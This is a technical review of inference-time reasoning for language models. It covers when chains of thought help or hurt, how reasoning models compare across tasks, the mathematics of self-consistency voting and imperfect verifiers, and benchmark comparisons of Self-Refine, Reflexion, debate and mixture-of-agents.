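Sprague and colleagues also report cases where a chain of reasoning lowered accuracy. They tested ten models, with worked examples in the prompt, on the reading comprehension part of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Eight scored lower with a chain than without one, one scored the same and one improved. Llama 8B fell from 70.3% to 60.2%. The answer to such a question is usually somewhere in the passage, and a model that writes its own paragraph first has more opportunity to depart from what the passage says.

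In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues looked for larger losses in accuracy. They drew on psychology experiments in which people do worse when they have to put their thinking into words, and tested three kinds of task: judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden pattern, recognising faces, and learning labels for items when the obvious rule has exceptions. Reasoning lowered accuracy in all three. On the letter strings, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 36.3 points below GPT-4o, but these are different models, so the extra reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

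A small automaton generates the letter strings, and Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a chain lets a model simulate an automaton. But here the model doesn't know the rules. It sees only examples and has to judge whether a new string resembles them. A chain is good at applying a rule the model already has, but in this task it seems to lead models to state a rule that is too simple and then apply it faithfully. The letter-string paper also reports tasks on which verbal thinking hurts people but not models, so human experience is only a rough guide to when a chain will hurt a model's performance.

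### Reasoning models by task

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, Microsoft, March 2025) compared four ordinary models and five reasoning models on eight tasks, usually with five runs per question.

| Task | What the model has to do | Best ordinary model | Best reasoning model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | Find true or false values that satisfy every clause | 25.4% | 96.1% | 70.7 |
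| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 26.7% | 78.0% | 51.3 |
| BA-Calendar | Find a meeting time under several constraints | 50.5% | 88.5% | 38.0 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | 47.8% | 85.0% | 37.2 |
| Travelling salesman | Find the shortest round trip | 20.5% | 56.4% | 35.9 |
| Maze | Answer questions about a path drawn in text | 56.5% | 80.0% | 23.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 62.8% | 77.7% | 14.9 |
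| SpatialMap | Infer directions between places on a described map | 77.2% | 83.8% | 6.6 |

Mathematics, logic and planning again gained most, this time over much higher baselines than direct answering would give, because the ordinary models also wrote chains of reasoning. Balachandran and colleagues deliberately left out commonsense tasks, noting that any improvement in newer models on these tasks might come from other parts of their training.

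No single reasoning model was best on every task. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best of the nine models on 3SAT and the travelling salesman problem, but it scored 62.0% on BA-Calendar, well behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 88.5%. DeepSeek R1 led on Omni-MATH with 85.0% but scored 47.5% on the mazes, below Llama 405B, which is not a reasoning model. The skill that models gain from training on mathematics evidently transfers unevenly to other tasks.

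3SAT gained twice as much as the travelling salesman problem, though both are hard in the worst case. Balachandran and colleagues point out that a model can check a 3SAT solution by going through the clauses, whereas checking that a round trip is the shortest takes as much work as finding it. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the importance of verification elsewhere. But the problems also differed in size. With 15 variables, the most in the test, there are 32,768 combinations, while 13 cities allow about 240 million round trips. The data don't separate the two explanations.

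On the science questions, reasoning seems to have helped chemistry about as much as physics. From GPT-4o to o1, accuracy rose by 32 points in physics (57.9% to 90.2%) and by almost as much in chemistry (37.4% to 66.9%). It rose by only 7 points in biology, but there were just 19 biology questions. Balachandran and colleagues report that reasoning models scored at least 25 points higher on physics than on chemistry or biology, and conclude that inference-time scaling doesn't help all domains equally. However, that comparison uses levels of accuracy, not gains, and chemistry started from a lower level than physics.

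They also measured how often at least one of five answers from an ordinary model was right. For GPT-4o on GPQA this was 74.2%, close to the best reasoning model's 77.7%. They take the small gap to mean that an ordinary model trained to pick out its best answers could nearly match reasoning models. The general idea is sound, but this figure can't support it.

 GPQA questions have four options, so five independent random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time.

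Models with similar scores often used very different numbers of tokens. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. On GPQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used three times as many tokens as o3-mini, which used twice as many as o1, and all three scored between 76% and 78%. Token use could also vary widely when the same model answered the same question repeatedly, even if it was right every time. This makes the price of a single answer hard to predict for anyone paying by the token.

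Models generally wrote longer chains for harder problems, with mixed results. On BA-Calendar, token use kept rising as the constraints tightened, and accuracy held up fairly well. On the travelling salesman problem, token use levelled off at around 11 cities while accuracy kept falling.

### When longer reasoning stops helping

The Microsoft study compares different models, so differences in size, data and training are mixed up with differences in chain length. Cutting off one model's reasoning at different points gives a cleaner comparison. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, did this with seven recent reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, on five multiple-choice tests. If a model hadn't finished when it reached the limit, they made it answer from what it had written so far.

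Without reasoning, the models averaged 53.4%. They averaged 71.7% when reasoning was cut off at 1,500 tokens, 75.0% at 4,000 tokens, and 76.9% with no cutoff. The first 1,500 tokens brought more than three quarters of the total gain at an estimated 38% of the full cost.

Losses on individual tests varied widely around the average. Stopping at 1,500 tokens lowered scores by 15.4 points on GPQA Diamond and 6.6 on SuperGPQA, a broader set of graduate-level questions, but by only 1.0 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 1.4 on the harder MedXpertQA. The models already scored 95.1% on MedQA, so they had little room to improve. MedXpertQA is better evidence that longer reasoning adds little on medical questions, because the models scored only 48.9% even with full reasoning. Medical questions depend heavily on knowledge, and if a model doesn't know a fact, further reasoning is unlikely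 to produce it.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also found, in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), that longer reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy on factual questions. For some models, it led to more invented answers.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues constructed tasks on which accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. One kind of task surrounds a trivial counting question, such as how many fruits someone has, with irrelevant numbers. Claude models increasingly tried to use those numbers as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's models were less affected by the distractions but tended to treat a question as the famous problem it resembled. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke such failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can reduce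 accuracy but not how common this is.

In *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025), Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues inserted a word such as "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish, to make it continue reasoning. On ordinary mathematics tests, accuracy rose at first and then fell. They argue that continued reasoning makes the final answers more varied, which initially raises the chance of hitting the right one but later scatters the answers too widely. However, forcing a model to continue is an unusual way to lengthen a chain, and a model that has learned to reason for longer may behave differently. Sharma and Chopra's sequential procedure also had models continue from their earlier work, and the extra steps improved results.

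### Long plans and the Apple puzzles

In theory, a single chain of reasoning should help a great deal with planning, but the results have often been disappointing. *SokoBench* (2026) tests reasoning models on simplified versions of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Performance fell consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. A solution of that length fits easily within the output limit, so the limit can't be the reason. Compounding errors may be enough to explain the drop, since at 97% accuracy per move a 25-move plan succeeds only 47% of the time.

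The best-known study of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on four puzzles whose size they could vary, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better with fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains, although they had tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning has a fundamental limit.

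Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which objected to the tests themselves. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At roughly ten tokens per move, the answer would need over 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the study had marked models as failing when they didn't solve them. When Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the moves, rather than a list of the moves, they could write one for 15 disks.

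Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues then repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that each side was partly right. When given only solvable river crossings, the models handled very large instances. They still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even though the 255-move solution fits comfortably within the token limit.

The evidence therefore supports a much narrower claim than the title of Apple's paper. Models of that period made mistakes in long, repetitive procedures that they could describe correctly. But compounding errors could explain the sudden collapse, as they could in the puzzles of Utsho and colleagues. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve the puzzle with eight disks 77% of the time, with ten disks 36% of the time and with twelve disks less than 2% of the time.

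### Effort settings in late 2026

Most current reasoning models have an effort setting that lets the user choose how long the chain should be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared low and high settings on 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants. On the main score, a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each, which makes sixteen correct answers in all.

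The table gives this score at low effort and at the highest effort tested. Token counts aren't comparable between companies.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Spatial | Vision | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 → 98.3 | 88.9 → 88.9 | 72.3 → 90.1 | 83.7 → 90.2 | 14 → 204 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 → 97.5 | 63.1 → 83.7 | 67.9 → 73.1 | 66.8 → 69.9 | 29 → 6,616 |
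| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 → 83.3 | 76.3 → 83.3 | 53.8 → 74.3 | 58.3 → 62.4 | 125 → 2,951 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8 → 97.5 | 88.9 → 83.3 | 81.5 → 86.4 | 81.8 → 77.3 | 787 → 9,852 |

The strict score magnifies small differences in single-answer accuracy. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, Gemini 4 Carbon's rise from 55.1% to 97.5% would correspond to single-answer accuracy rising from about 96% to 99.8%. The error rate would still fall from about 4% to 0.2%, which matters to anyone who runs the model thousands of times.

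Averaged over the 18 models, the gains from high effort fit the serial-computation argument quite well. They were 29.7 points for logical deduction, 26.2 for carrying out symbolic procedures, 19.6 for arithmetic and 13.8 for commonsense and physical reasoning. The logical deduction figure comes from only two groups of questions and the arithmetic figure from three, compared with eight for symbolic procedures, so their exact order means little.

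At the other end, counting objects in a picture gained 1.9 points and reading arrows or pointers gained 2.0. A chain should help with counting, which is a serial task, but careful counting won't correct the total if a model asked to count steaming mugs hasn't registered that one has no steam. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested 24 models on intuitive judgements about images, traces 53% of the failures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest involved things a viewer has to infer, such as what someone intends to do.

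Even on text, high effort isn't always worth the extra tokens. Gemini 4 Neon used over twelve times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its overall score didn't improve. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a smaller model, went from 601 tokens to 13,775, and its overall score fell by 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. Both models already used several hundred tokens at the low setting, which is probably as many as easy questions need. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 14 tokens at its low setting, and raising that to 204 added 18 points.

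Even at the highest settings, the models remained inconsistent. About half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. The rest came from questions that it got right on only some attempts, and for those, a second or third chain might succeed where the first one failed.

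## Sampling several answers and voting

A second or third chain of reasoning is useful only if there is some way to choose between the answers. Self-consistency chooses by counting. If aᵢ is the final answer of the i-th of n chains, it returns

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a],

the answer that the most chains reached. The program has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer, ignore chains that never reached an answer, and break ties by a fixed rule.

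Early gains from voting were large. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 chains raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The guide also says that accuracy keeps rising with the number of chains, but more and more slowly. Accuracy follows this pattern on only some questions.

### The chance that a majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain is right with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of chains, the probability that most of them are right is

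P = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n chains are right. With n = 5 and p = 0.6, the terms for three, four and five right chains are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so voting raises the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.683. With p = 0.4, the chance falls to 0.317. On a test made up half of each kind of question, the average is 50% with or without voting.

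As the number of chains grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if each chain's probability of being right, p, is above one half, and 0 if p is below one half. The closer p is to one half, the more chains this takes. With 101 chains, the majority is right 98% of the time if p = 0.6, but only 58% of the time if p = 0.51.

Wang and colleagues, who compared seven techniques at similar budgets, extend this model to a whole test by letting p vary between questions. With enough chains, the score approaches the share of questions with p above one half. They infer that if voting steadily improves a test score, then for most of the questions the language model must have a better than even chance of answering correctly. This holds only for questions with two possible answers.

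### More than two answers

If many answers are possible, the right one can win the vote without a majority, by being the most frequent. Suppose 40% of chains are right and each of six wrong answers gets 10%. A vote over five chains, with ties broken at random, is then right about 60% of the time. If all the wrong chains gave the same answer, the vote would be right only 32% of the time.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed a public set of 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. About 27% of single answers were right, and the model got more than half of its answers right on only 20% of the problems. Voting still solved 45% of them. On more than half of the problems that voting solved, the model was usually wrong, but its mistakes were scattered enough that the right answer was still the most common one.

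How much the wrong answers scatter depends on the form of the answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is now the number of wrong answers to the problem and nₐ is how many of them give the particular wrong answer a. The table shows the average for Qwen3-8B, an open model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. The last column gives the value for wrong answers picked at random.

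| Test | Form of the answer | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | A whole number | 0.14 | 0.26 | Near 0 |
| MATH-500 | A number or expression | 0.38 | 0.51 | Near 0 |
| MMLU-Pro | One of ten options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| GPQA Diamond | One of four options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

Wrong answers agree far more often on multiple-choice questions than on open mathematical ones, and the number of options alone doesn't explain the gap. On a yes/no question, the agreement index is always 1 because only one wrong answer is possible. Voting therefore suits arithmetic best and is less useful for commonsense questions like those in StrategyQA, where a model that gets a fact wrong is likely to get it wrong the same way each time.

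Correct plans and programs can differ from one another, just as wrong ones do, so they can split the vote. That may be why, in Sys2Bench, voting helped Llama 8B on GSM8K's math problems but hardly at all on Blocksworld's planning problems. Voting on the text of programs would fail for the same reason, but two programs could count as the same answer if they gave the same outputs on the same inputs.

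### Why the gains level off

With enough samples, voting returns the model's most common answer to each question. Its accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions for which that answer is right, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. On their MATH-500 data, voting was close to its ceiling of 45% by about 64 samples. Going from 64 to 256 samples used four times as many tokens and changed accuracy little.

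Accuracy can also rise and then fall as more answers are sampled. For example, a test might consist of two-answer questions where p is 0.8 for 60% of them and 0.45 for the other 40%.

| Chains in the vote | Accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 11 | 74% |
| 101 | 66% |
| No limit | 60% |

Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly, then barely improves after about eleven chains. Accuracy on the others falls slowly because p is close to one half, but these losses eventually outweigh the early gains.

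Wang and colleagues selected questions on which the most common answer was wrong and found that accuracy fell as they added samples. The selection almost guarantees that result, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers the chance of a right answer, using 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. It did so on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Accuracy can rise even when voting hurts most questions, because a question that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most ten percentage points, while one that it gets right 40% of the time can gain up to sixty. Counting the questions harmed therefore makes voting look worse than it was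 for the total score.

Agreement between samples was a poor guide to where voting helps and which answers to trust. Among the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and Llama's 28.6%. Bahuguna also used agreement to save tokens, stopping after eight samples if at least six agreed and otherwise continuing to 64. This matched the accuracy of always using 64 while drawing only 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama.

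Stronger models have the same weakness. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Voting helped on two of them, but on the third the model gave the wrong answer, 2, more often than the right one, 4, and accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. The experiment was small, with five trials per problem, and its low temperature of 0.1 limited how much the samples could differ.

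*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also found that gains with newer models levelled off early and sometimes reversed. It suggests that extra samples add noise on problems the model has already solved. That seems unlikely, because more independent votes make the result on such problems more stable. Unless the decline was just chance, a better explanation is that the model's most common answer to some questions is wrong.

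### Shared mistakes

People often attribute the limits of voting to correlated errors, which can mean two things. The samples could influence one another, as they do in a debate, or they could be independent draws from a model that tends to make the same mistake. Bay and Yearick found almost no sign of dependence between repeated draws. Across five separate runs, the model's success rate on each problem varied hardly more than chance would predict. Voting was limited because the model's most common answer was often wrong, which more draws can't fix.

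In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini answered questions about things a video implies but doesn't show. Voting over three answers scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single call. When the model misread a scene, for instance by counting the same person twice across two shots, it often did so in at least two of the three runs.

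Voters from different models do have correlated errors in the statistical sense. If each pair of n voters has an error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models used as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By this formula, the nine were worth about two.

Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. In Althoubi's experiments, the collision index rose in all ten comparisons between the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning on and off, covering five tests and two model sizes. It also rose in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to problems on which both versions made at least two errors, so the increase isn't just due to the reasoning version failing on harder problems.

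Sampling several answers can still help a reasoning model, though there is little to gain on a test it has nearly mastered. On MATH-500, taking eight samples instead of one raised scores by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models already scored about 95% with one sample, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both groups. On the other four tests, voting removed 16% of the errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others. Reasoning makes a bad vote harder to correct, but it also leaves fewer questions on which the vote could go wrong.

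Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident answers more weight, using eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations did significantly better than a plain vote count after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes differed only 1.5% of the time, and the weighted vote was right in 56% of those cases.

### Coverage and selection

Voting can fail on a question that the model has answered correctly many times. Coverage needs only one right sample out of k. On a single problem, it is

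1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

which approaches 1 for any p above zero. On a whole test, unequal difficulty can lower it a great deal. If p is 0.1 for every problem, 20 samples give 88% coverage. If p is 0.19 for half of the problems and 0.01 for the rest, the average accuracy is the same but coverage is only 58%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. Bay and Yearick reanalysed its GSM8K samples, and the table shows the results alongside those from their MATH-500 data.

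| Test and model | One sample | Voting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 77% | 87% | 100%, with 10,000 samples |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 93% | 97% | 100%, with 10,000 samples |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.2 1B | 27% | 45% | 88%, with 256 samples |

On 43% of the problems, the smallest model produced a right answer that voting didn't return. Some of these right answers were probably luck, because many school problems have a small whole number as the answer, and a model that makes thousands of attempts will sometimes reach it through faulty reasoning. Coverage therefore somewhat overstates what the model can do.

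### Checking instead of counting

If a program can recognise every right answer, accuracy equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. The program can pick out a right answer that appears only once in a hundred samples, however common the wrong ones are. A checker could have done this with GPT-4's chains of thought on Game of 24.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that sampling produces candidate answers but doesn't show which of them is right. Identifying the right one takes further information, such as the result of running a program, checking a proof or testing a constraint. Best-of-N is therefore a better choice than voting where an exact checker exists, as for algorithmic puzzles, formal plans and proofs that a program can parse. Arithmetic word problems have only trained verifiers, but their answers are easy to count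 in a vote. Extra samples help least on commonsense questions, which have no exact checker and whose wrong answers tend to agree.

Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. If a = pτ + (1 − p)f is the chance that it accepts any given sample, the chance of returning a right answer from N samples is

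S = [1 − (1 − a)ᴺ] · pτ/a.

The bracketed term is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one sample, and pτ/a is the share of accepted samples that are right. Drawing more samples increases only the bracketed term. The next table compares a perfect verifier with one that accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, on a problem the model solves in 5% of its attempts.

| Samples | Perfect verifier | Verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers |
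|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% |
| 20 | 64% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves the general version of this pattern. A slightly flawed verifier performs almost as well as a perfect one when there are few samples, but with many samples its false acceptances cap its performance.

The ceiling is lowest on the hardest problems. If the model in this example were right half the time, the ceiling with the same verifier would be 95%. It is 51% when the model is right 5% of the time, because wrong answers outnumber right ones by nineteen to one and even a small share of them makes up about half of what the verifier accepts. Running the verifier again only partly helps, because a wrong answer that passes once is likely to pass again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that repeated checks of the same answer aren't independent.

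Trained verifiers usually score an answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. Hariri and colleagues point out that returning the highest-scoring answer can make accuracy fall as N grows. With more candidates, it is more likely that a wrong one has features that the verifier overrates.

In programming, the score can depend heavily on how well the solutions are checked. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 15 solutions to each of five problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. They didn't use voting, because the programs varied too much. A single solution per problem earned 77 points in total. Letting the model choose among the 15 raised this to 93, and choosing by the official test scores raised it to 185, about double. The last figure is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve with the same programs, because it relies on test scores that the model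 couldn't see.

### Verifiers and varied samples

Studies rarely report results for voting, a trained verifier and coverage on the same problems. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, report all three and also test whether sampling different kinds of solution helps. They took 469 competition problems that can be solved in at least three ways and had GPT-5.2 write a plan for each approach. Three smaller models then wrote 16 solutions per problem, either all following one plan or divided among four. The average quality of a single solution was the same in both conditions. For best-of-N, a trained verifier with 7 billion parameters scored every step, and each solution received its lowest step score.

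| Model | Approaches | Voting | Best-of-N | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 58.1% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 45.0% | 46.5% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 65.2% | 72.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 71.6% | 78.8% | 89.2% |

The verifier beat voting by 7 to 9 points for Qwen and GPT-4o mini, but not consistently for Llama. With four approaches and four samples, best-of-N led voting for Llama by 48.9% to 45.6%, but with 16 samples voting led by 2.5 points. This may be because the verifier comes from the Qwen family and judges Llama's solutions less well. The comparison also gives both methods the same number of samples but not the same amount of computation. The verifier has 7 billion parameters and must read every solution from a model less than half its size, and voting could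 use that computation to sample more chains.

Varied approaches helped all three methods. Voting probably benefited because solutions that follow different plans are less likely to contain the same mistake. But a much stronger model supplied the plans, so the four-approach condition had extra information as well as variety. When GPT-4o mini generated its own approaches, the gain for voting shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4, and the gain for best-of-N was no longer statistically significant. The method also depends on choosing problems that can be solved in several ways, which excludes many that people would want to use it on.

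Raising the temperature is a simpler way to vary the samples. Liu, Chao and colleagues (2025) found in *Bag of Tricks for Inference-time Computation of LLM Reasoning* that tuning the temperature could improve reasoning performance by up to 5%. However, a higher temperature also makes each chain more likely to go wrong.

### Voting on open-ended answers

Explanations, summaries and advice have no final answer to count, but a program can still look for agreement in their meaning. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then groups the embeddings and returns the response nearest the centre of the largest group. Similarly, *ModeX* (Choi, 2026) links similar responses into a network and picks a central one from the main group. This method improved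 results on summaries, programs and mathematics without a verifier.

The gains can be very small when there is no right answer. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) tested an embedding-based method with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and up to 64 samples. On 200 MATH-500 problems, the method raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 59% to 67.5%. On open-ended requests, where GPT-4o mini scored the answers on a ten-point scale, it added at most 0.3 points for any of the models.

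The main reason was that the samples were nearly all alike. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", Qwen gave 64 answers that began the same way and differed only in the factors they listed. On a typical request, 97% of its responses fell into one group, compared with 38% for the same model before instruction tuning. These figures may exaggerate the similarity, since embeddings can group responses that share a format but give different advice. Still, returning the most central response without forming groups worked just as well.

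Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 made the responses more varied but lowered their quality by 0.81 points. Voting recovered only about 0.17 of that, so the result was worse than a single response at the normal temperature.

Even when the responses vary, the most typical one isn't necessarily the best. If most samples give the usual advice and one mentions something important about the user's situation, voting for the most typical response will discard that sample.

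## Self-criticism, debate and combining drafts

A vote uses only the final answer of each chain. Self-Refine, Reflexion, multi-agent debate and mixture-of-agents have a model read complete solutions and write new ones in response. This can recover a right answer that a vote would miss if the model can tell sound reasoning from unsound, but otherwise the model may also abandon right answers.

### Who reads what

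In Mirzaei's version of Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its solution three times, and the final answer comes from the last revision. The method doesn't compare that revision with earlier drafts, so a bad revision replaces a good draft.

Reflexion retries only if the model judges its latest answer to be wrong. The prompt for each retry includes the model's notes on its earlier attempts. Three retries bring the total to ten calls. Mirzaei also ran a forced version, which skips the judgement and always retries three times.

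In Mirzaei's debates, three copies of the model each answer three times. Before its second and third answers, each copy reads the other two copies' latest solutions. The program then takes a vote over the three final answers.

Mixture-of-agents, which dates from 2024, arranges model calls in layers. Several proposers answer independently in the first layer. In each middle layer, every proposer reads all the answers from the layer before and writes a new answer that combines them. The last layer is a single call to an aggregator, which reads the previous layer's answers and writes the final one. The proposers can be different models, but Wunderlich and colleagues used copies of one model.

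| Technique | What the model reads | Calls in a typical setup | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Its own latest solution and its critique | 7 | The last revision |
| Reflexion | Its notes on earlier attempts | Up to 10 | The first attempt it accepts, or the last one |
| Debate | The other copies' latest solutions | 9, with three copies answering three times | A vote over the last answers |
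| Mixture-of-agents | Every solution from the previous layer | 16, with five proposers and four layers | One solution written by the aggregator |

Debate and mixture-of-agents are more similar than their names suggest. In the version of debate that Wunderlich and colleagues ran, each copy keeps the earlier exchanges in its prompt, so the prompt grows every round, while a proposer in mixture-of-agents receives only the previous layer's outputs. Debate also ends by counting the copies' answers, whereas mixture-of-agents ends by writing a response.

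### Thirty-six comparisons on mathematics

Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. The seven techniques include a single chain at temperature zero and two versions of Reflexion, counted separately. Mirzaei ran only four of them on the largest model, making 36 comparisons in total. The table shows how many points each technique scored above or below a vote that generated the same number of tokens. An asterisk marks a difference that stayed significant after correction within its column.

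| Technique | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
| Reflexion, forced | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
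| Best-of-N, model picks | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |

All ten asterisks mark results worse than voting. Only best-of-N with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH-500, remain significantly worse after a correction for all 36 comparisons.

All six positive differences come from techniques that generated barely more text than one chain. With voting limited to the same amount of text, the "vote" is a single chain sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so these comparisons mostly measure the effect of temperature. In the 24 comparisons where a technique generated substantially more text than one chain, it always scored below voting. Those 24 aren't independent, since the techniques in a column share questions and a baseline. Mirzaei's more cautious test counts each column once and gives a p-value of 1/64, or about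 1.6%.

Self-Refine matched the single chain's accuracy in five of the six columns and was 2.6 points lower in the sixth, while using about five to six times as many tokens. Either its revisions almost never changed the answer, or they introduced as many errors as they fixed. Its deficit in the table comes mainly from the accuracy that voting gained with the same number of tokens.

With the 1.5B model, Reflexion never retried an answer. The model judged all 300 of its answers correct, although about a quarter of its GSM8K answers and more than half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. Reflexion was therefore just a single chain followed by a short verdict, and it looked like one of the better techniques because it used so little compute. If Mirzaei had recorded only accuracy and compute, this result would have looked like evidence that reflection works.

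The 3B model did retry, on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. Judging by the single chain's score, only about 39% of its first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so it must have rejected many correct ones. On each test, Reflexion answered one more question correctly than the single chain, using 2.4 times as many tokens on GSM8K and 4.7 times as many on MATH-500. A different wording of the judging prompt might have changed how often either model retried, but the forced version, which doesn't depend on that prompt, never scored above the single chain.

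Mathematics is a hard test for self-criticism, because a critique either leaves the answer unchanged or changes it at the risk of making it wrong. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where a draft can improve in many small ways and there is often no single answer to choose by majority vote. Mirzaei's results don't show that Self-Refine fails at that kind of writing.

### Judging the same eight samples

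Comparing whole techniques leaves some doubt about which part caused a loss. Best-of-N allows a cleaner test. Mirzaei compared each model's choice among its eight solutions with the most common answer in the same eight, so only the final step differed.

| Model and test | One sampled chain | Model picks from eight | Counting the eight | Lead of counting, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% | 8.0 (3.3 to 13.3) |
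| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% | 11.3 (6.0 to 17.3) |
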